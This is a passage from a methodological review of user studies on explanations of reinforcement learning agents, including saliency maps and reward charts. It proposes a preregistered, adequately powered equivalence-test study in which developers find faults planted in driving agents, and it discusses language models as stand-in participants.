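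Meta-analyses of people working with AI, such as *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), can draw on many more experiments. But how well a person and an AI perform together depends on how good each is at the task, as well as on any explanation, so an average across such teams does not estimate the effect of explanations.

The 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed bear more directly on the question, and their results for tested understanding were mixed. If explanations had no effect and researchers published everything, we would expect few significant results, with about as many harms as benefits. We would expect mostly benefits as studies improve if explanations generally worked. Mixed results suggest that the benefit depends on the explanation and the task, although counting findings can't rule out that small samples produced much of the variation.

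A study of image classifiers suggests that saliency maps may have a modest effect on people's predictions. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. People who saw maps for similar photographs were right 60.7 per cent of the time, against 55.1 per cent for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. If the Ms Pac-Man maps had the same 5.6-point effect, a study with groups of 20, like that of Iyer and colleagues, would detect it only about one time in three.

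*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a way to check whether an explanation could have helped. The method estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only people's unaided answers, and how well it could do using both those answers and the explanation. The difference is the most that the explanation could add to what people already know. If it is close to zero, we should expect a null result however many people take part.

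The paper applies this calculation to two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, they judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion. Explanations helped little there because, according to the analysis, none of them contained much information that people's own judgments lacked. A larger sample would therefore not have changed this null result. Nobody seems to have done the same calculation for the saliency studies, but it would test whether maps helped in Breakout because they supplied missing information.

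### Could selective publication explain the positive results?

Selective publication, in which studies with favourable results are more likely to be published, can make a weak method look effective even if every published study is honest. Small studies that reach significance exaggerate weak effects, a bias known as the winner's curse. If only those studies appeared, readers would see a consistent set of large benefits.

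Selection can also happen within a paper, when researchers report only the task or comparison that worked. Of the four saliency studies, the two with the most favourable results reported no significance tests for people's performance, and the other two reported tests but found no significant overall benefit. We would expect this pattern if authors and reviewers examined favourable results less carefully. But four studies are far too few to establish that, and the favourable studies also used tasks that suited saliency maps better.

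Published null results count against an extreme version of the selective-publication explanation. Iyer and colleagues invented the maps they tested and still reported that these were no better than screenshots for prediction. Huber and colleagues had predicted that maps would help and reported that they mostly did not. However, Iyer and colleagues also had a new technique to report, and Huber and colleagues had successful policy summaries. A paper with only a null result might have been harder to publish. Without a register of planned studies, nobody can say how many such results are missing, so selective publication remains a plausible but unmeasured cause.

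### How much each account explains

Most individual null results in this field are inconclusive because the samples were small. Both the prediction study by Iyer and colleagues and the Overcooked experiment by Fernandes and Sardinha could have missed a modest benefit. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the very large differences between the three types of map in the chess experiment, or for the object scores in the study by Huber and colleagues.

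Differences between tasks probably explain more of the contradictions than any other single weakness. No team has tested one set of saliency maps on all the tasks, so this is a judgment based on SARFA's opposite results in chess and goal identification, the disagreement between measures in the Ms Pac-Man study, and similar reversals outside reinforcement learning, such as the one Buçinca and colleagues found with photographs of food.

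The prediction about weak baselines is largely untested for saliency maps. Nobody has repeated the Breakout experiment with a group that simply watched the clips twice, or the chess experiment with a group that received an equally strong hint in another form. Either control might reduce the reported benefit.

The explanations themselves are most likely to be at fault in the case of the maps that Huber and colleagues tested. These maps were incomplete, most people made little use of them, and they brought no significant benefit, whereas better-chosen clips did. But we shouldn't conclude that all explanations of agents are at fault. Septon and colleagues kept much of the same design but replaced the maps with reward bar charts, which improved people's judgments in both the driving and the Ms Pac-Man experiments (p < 0.02 and p < 0.001). The driving experiment was no larger than the one with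 maps, so sample size is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the charts came close to showing the answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better explanation and how much from an easier test.

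## What would a study that could settle the matter look like?

The study would need a narrow question, such as whether a written explanation helps developers find a fault in a trained driving agent, because no single study can settle whether explanations of agents help in general. It would give developers agents with known faults, compare the explanation with both a placebo and no explanation, and include enough people for a null result to be informative.

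### Developers, planted faults and three groups

The participants should be people who train or repair agents. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues) points out that an engineer debugging a system may insist on a faithful explanation, while a layperson may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter. A test on laypeople could therefore favour the wrong method.

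The closest existing study is in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*. The researchers built a faulty highway-driving agent from two policies. The first drove normally until the agent was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, which triggered a second policy that tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken an AI course looked for the trigger, eight with a tool for searching video clips and five with a policy summary. Final answers averaged 1.88 points out of 3 with the search tool and 1.40 with the summary. The difference is d ≈ 0.4, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.7 to 1.5. The study had no group without explanations.

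Researchers could use the same construction to make many test cases. Combining four lanes, four positions relative to another car and three kinds of bad driving would give 48 faulty agents, built from only one normal policy and three bad ones. Each developer would examine eight randomly chosen agents for six minutes each, and name each agent's trigger by picking a lane and a position from menus.

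The main measure would be how many of the eight triggers a developer names exactly. A guess would be right one time in 16. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants chose which of two agents was flawed, so a guess was right half the time. Adding a couple of healthy agents would show whether explanations also lead people to report faults that don't exist.

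All participants would watch the same clips, but the text beside them would differ between groups.

| Group | Text beside each clip |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Placebo | A description of what the clip already shows, such as "The car moved from lane 2 to lane 3" |
| Explanation | A sentence from the explanation method, such as "The car would have stayed in lane 2 if no car had been below it" |

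The real and placebo explanations should take equally long to read, so that any advantage of the real one must come from its content. The real explanation may reveal the trigger, because developers want that information, but the method that generates it should not take the identity of the fault as input.

Assigning people to separate groups avoids a problem in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), which tested a tool for finding bugs in training programs. Every participant first spent 15 minutes looking for planted faults without the tool, then continued looking with the tool, so any further faults they found could be due to either the tool or the extra time.

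### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers have to decide the smallest benefit that would matter. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests asking what result would change practice. Suppose developers find four of the eight triggers on average, with a standard deviation of two. An effect of d = 0.3 would then mean finding 0.6 more triggers, or about one more fault for every 13 agents examined. A team might well adopt an explanation method for that, but probably not for much less, since reading explanations takes time.

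This threshold is a judgment, and other researchers could reasonably choose a different one. When there is no practical or theoretical threshold, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. That is better than no threshold, but it reflects the researchers' resources rather than the developers' needs.

By the usual power formula, a test for a difference needs about 175 people per group to detect d = 0.3 with 80 per cent power. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 needs slightly more, assuming the true effect is zero:

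n per group = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.3² ≈ 191

The study would have 573 participants, with 191 each receiving the explanation, a placebo or no explanation. To show that the explanation's content helps, the group that receives it has to outperform both other groups. If its true advantage over each is 0.3 standard deviations, the chance that both comparisons are significant is about 73 per cent.

### How an equivalence test turns a null result into evidence

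In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption, whereas in an equivalence test they start by assuming there is an effect large enough to matter.

1. They fix a margin in advance, here 0.6 triggers in either direction.
2. They test whether the data rule out a benefit of 0.6 triggers or more.
3. They test whether the data rule out a harm of 0.6 triggers or more.
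4. If both tests are significant at the 5 per cent level, they conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin.

Suppose the explanation group finds 0.1 more triggers than the placebo group. The standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/191) ≈ 0.205. The difference is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.205 ≈ 2.4 standard errors below the upper margin and (0.6 + 0.1)/0.205 ≈ 3.4 above the lower one. Both distances exceed the required 1.65, so the explanation has no worthwhile advantage over the placebo.

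Researchers can reach the same conclusion by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here it runs from −0.24 to 0.44. With 30 people per group, the interval around the same difference of 0.1 would run from −0.76 to 0.96, too wide to rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a harm of the same size.

With 191 people per group, the possible conclusions are:

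| Observed difference, in either direction | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.26 triggers | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.26 to 0.40 triggers | Unresolved |
| More than 0.40 triggers | The groups differ |

Even if the difference were statistically significant, the true benefit could be too small to matter. To show that the benefit is at least 0.6 triggers, the study would have to observe a difference of more than about 1.0.

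Researchers often skip equivalence tests and treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on non-significance alone. Equivalence tests also seem to be rare in explainable RL. Shymanski and colleagues used them in a pension experiment, but it didn't involve a reinforcement learning agent.

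### What it would cost

The study would take each person about an hour, with 10 minutes of training and 48 minutes of testing. Published pay rates give a rough estimate of the fees for 573 people.

| Source of the pay rate | Payment | Hourly rate | Fees for 573 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interactive Explanations*, online workers | $4.50 for 32 minutes, plus up to $0.90 | $8.50–10.30 | $4,900–5,900 |
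| Madumal and colleagues, online workers | $8.50 for 40 minutes | $12.75 | $7,300 |
| Towers and colleagues, online workers | £5 for 14 minutes | £21.20 | £12,200 |
| *Interactive Explanations*, graduate students | $15 for 45 minutes | $20 | $11,500 |

Many research groups could afford these sums, which leave out platform fees and staff time. But online workers are a poor choice for this study. According to *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, such workers want to finish quickly, and it was hard to design a task that motivated them to explore an agent. The researchers therefore chose graduate students to stand in for developers.

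Professional developers would cost much more. At an assumed $100 an hour, fees for 573 developers would total $57,300, and recruiting that many might be harder than paying them. A within-subject design, in which each developer works under all three conditions on different agents, is more realistic. It would need about 96 developers for the equivalence test if a person's scores under any two conditions correlate at 0.5. With eight agents per condition, each session would last about two and a half hours, and fees would total $24,000.

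The disadvantage is that developers who read a useful explanation of one trigger may guess what kind of trigger to look for in the next agent. Varying the order of the conditions spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it, so the explanation could still look less useful than it is.

### Publishing the plan first

The researchers would preregister the main score, the two comparisons, the margin, the sample size, the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding people. They would also preregister how they will divide participants by experience, if they plan to do so. Paleja and colleagues chose the boundary between Minecraft novices and experts after seeing the data, and preregistering it would have made their result more convincing.

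Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they label them that way. But preregistration can't fix a badly written placebo, and it does little good if nobody compares the published paper with the plan.

In a registered report, a stricter form of preregistration, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. This also reduces selective publication. It is unclear how many explainable RL researchers preregister their studies.

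### Treating both people and faults as samples

Some developers are better than others, so each person's eight answers tend to resemble one another and should not be analysed as independent. Suppose each group has 191 people, giving 1,528 answers, and the explanation group gets 54 per cent right while the placebo group gets 50 per cent. With the standard deviation assumed above, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 percentage points and p ≈ 0.12, which leaves the question unresolved. Treating every answer as independent would shrink the standard error to 1.8 points and give p ≈ 0.03, making the result look positive.

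Towers and colleagues made this kind of mistake when they tested whether correct answers took longer than incorrect ones. They treated the 400 answers for each explanation method as separate observations, although they came from 100 people, some of whom probably read faster than others. One of the four methods gave a significant result (p = 0.029), but it would not remain significant after a correction for four tests either. These problems don't affect the accuracy figures.

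The faults are a sample too. An explanation might work well for one fault and badly for another, so a result from eight faults may not hold for others. Suppose the benefit varies between faults with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With eight faults in the whole study, this variation adds a standard error of 10/√8 ≈ 3.5 points. Recruiting more people would not reduce it, but using 48 faults would reduce it to 1.4 points.

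A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of variation:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × explanation + c × placebo + developer + fault + (fault × explanation)

Here "explanation" and "placebo" are each 1 for people in the group of that name and 0 for everyone else. The developer term allows for differences in skill, and the fault term for differences in difficulty. The last term allows the explanation to help more with some faults than with others. The effect of the explanation's content is b − c.

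The calculation behind the sample size of 191 accounted only for differences between people. If the benefit also varied between the 48 faults as described, the chance of demonstrating equivalence when the average effect is zero would fall from 80 to about 64 per cent. The researchers should run a pilot to estimate this variation, then add people or faults if necessary.

In *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend the simpler precaution of analysing performance on individual questions instead of combining the answers into a total score. This would at least show whether an average benefit came from a few unusually easy faults.

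### Language models as participants

Researchers could screen explanation methods with language models before paying developers to evaluate them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) used 14 models in place of the participants in five earlier studies of explanations, none of them about reinforcement learning. The average correlation between the models' and the participants' rankings of the explanations was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

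In the study most like debugging, 70 healthcare professionals had used one of three explanation dashboards to improve a classifier. The average correlation there was 0.57. Six models reproduced the human order exactly, but two had negative correlations. With only three dashboards, a random order would correlate positively half the time, so positive results from 12 of the 14 models are encouraging. But these results aren't independent, because models trained on similar text may share the same biases.

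Simulated participants are least reliable when the difference between explanations is small. Kenny and colleagues show that a model is guaranteed to rank two explanations in the same order as people do only if its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between the human averages. In the driving study, the smallest gap of interest is 7.5 percentage points. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested an AI agent on retail tasks with simulated users, and replacing one user model with another changed the agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. Running a model 191 times doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the variation in that model's answers rather than the differences among developers.

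*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) had similarly mixed results. The seven language models it tested reproduced most of the conclusions of a study comparing causal and counterfactual explanations, but the match depended on the model and on whether it could see its earlier answers. *ConSim* (2025) also uses language models to run large experiments cheaply, to decide which studies with people are worth funding.

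The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues are planning, in which a language model repairs broken agents, includes two useful controls: a model that receives no explanation method, and one that receives a plain description of the fault. The second shows roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help. They score each repair as

(repaired performance − broken performance) / (healthy performance − broken performance)

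so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a full repair. They predict that some methods will do harm by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

Rachum and colleagues call the benchmark a filter, not a substitute for people, and suggest checking it against interviews with about 12 software developers. They expect a method that fails with a language model to be unlikely to help a person. This may be true of text, but it is less convincing for video, which was the most successful format in the Ms Pac-Man goal identification study. If the model is poor at interpreting moving images, a method that people would find useful could fail the benchmark. However, if a coding agent will do the debugging in practice, it is the right participant, and researchers don't need to show that it behaves like a person.

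### Shared agents and replication

Several laboratories could divide the work. If six each recruited 32 people per group, they would reach the required total, and each would run a study about the size of the StarCraft experiment. They would need to use the same agents, explanations, instructions and preregistered analysis. They could then also check whether the result varied between laboratories.

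Some of what such a study needs already exists in explainable RL. Towers and colleagues published their trained agents, explanation methods and anonymised survey answers, so another team could repeat their study or add the control group it lacked, which would see no explanations. Septon and colleagues reused much of the design of an earlier Ms Pac-Man study to test a different kind of explanation. But Gyevnar and Towers write that the field still lacks standardised benchmarks, and they suggest competitions as one way to move researchers towards more realistic problems. Replications are rare in explainable AI generally, according to a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues.

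A shared set of faults would become less useful over time, as researchers adjusted their methods to it and the answers appeared in language models' training data. Organisers could keep some faults secret and replace them regularly. They should also include faults from real projects, because planted triggers don't resemble every problem that developers face. Rachum and colleagues mention errors in data processing and mismatches between training and deployment software. Such faults are harder to isolate, and researchers may not know the full cause, so answers would be harder to mark.
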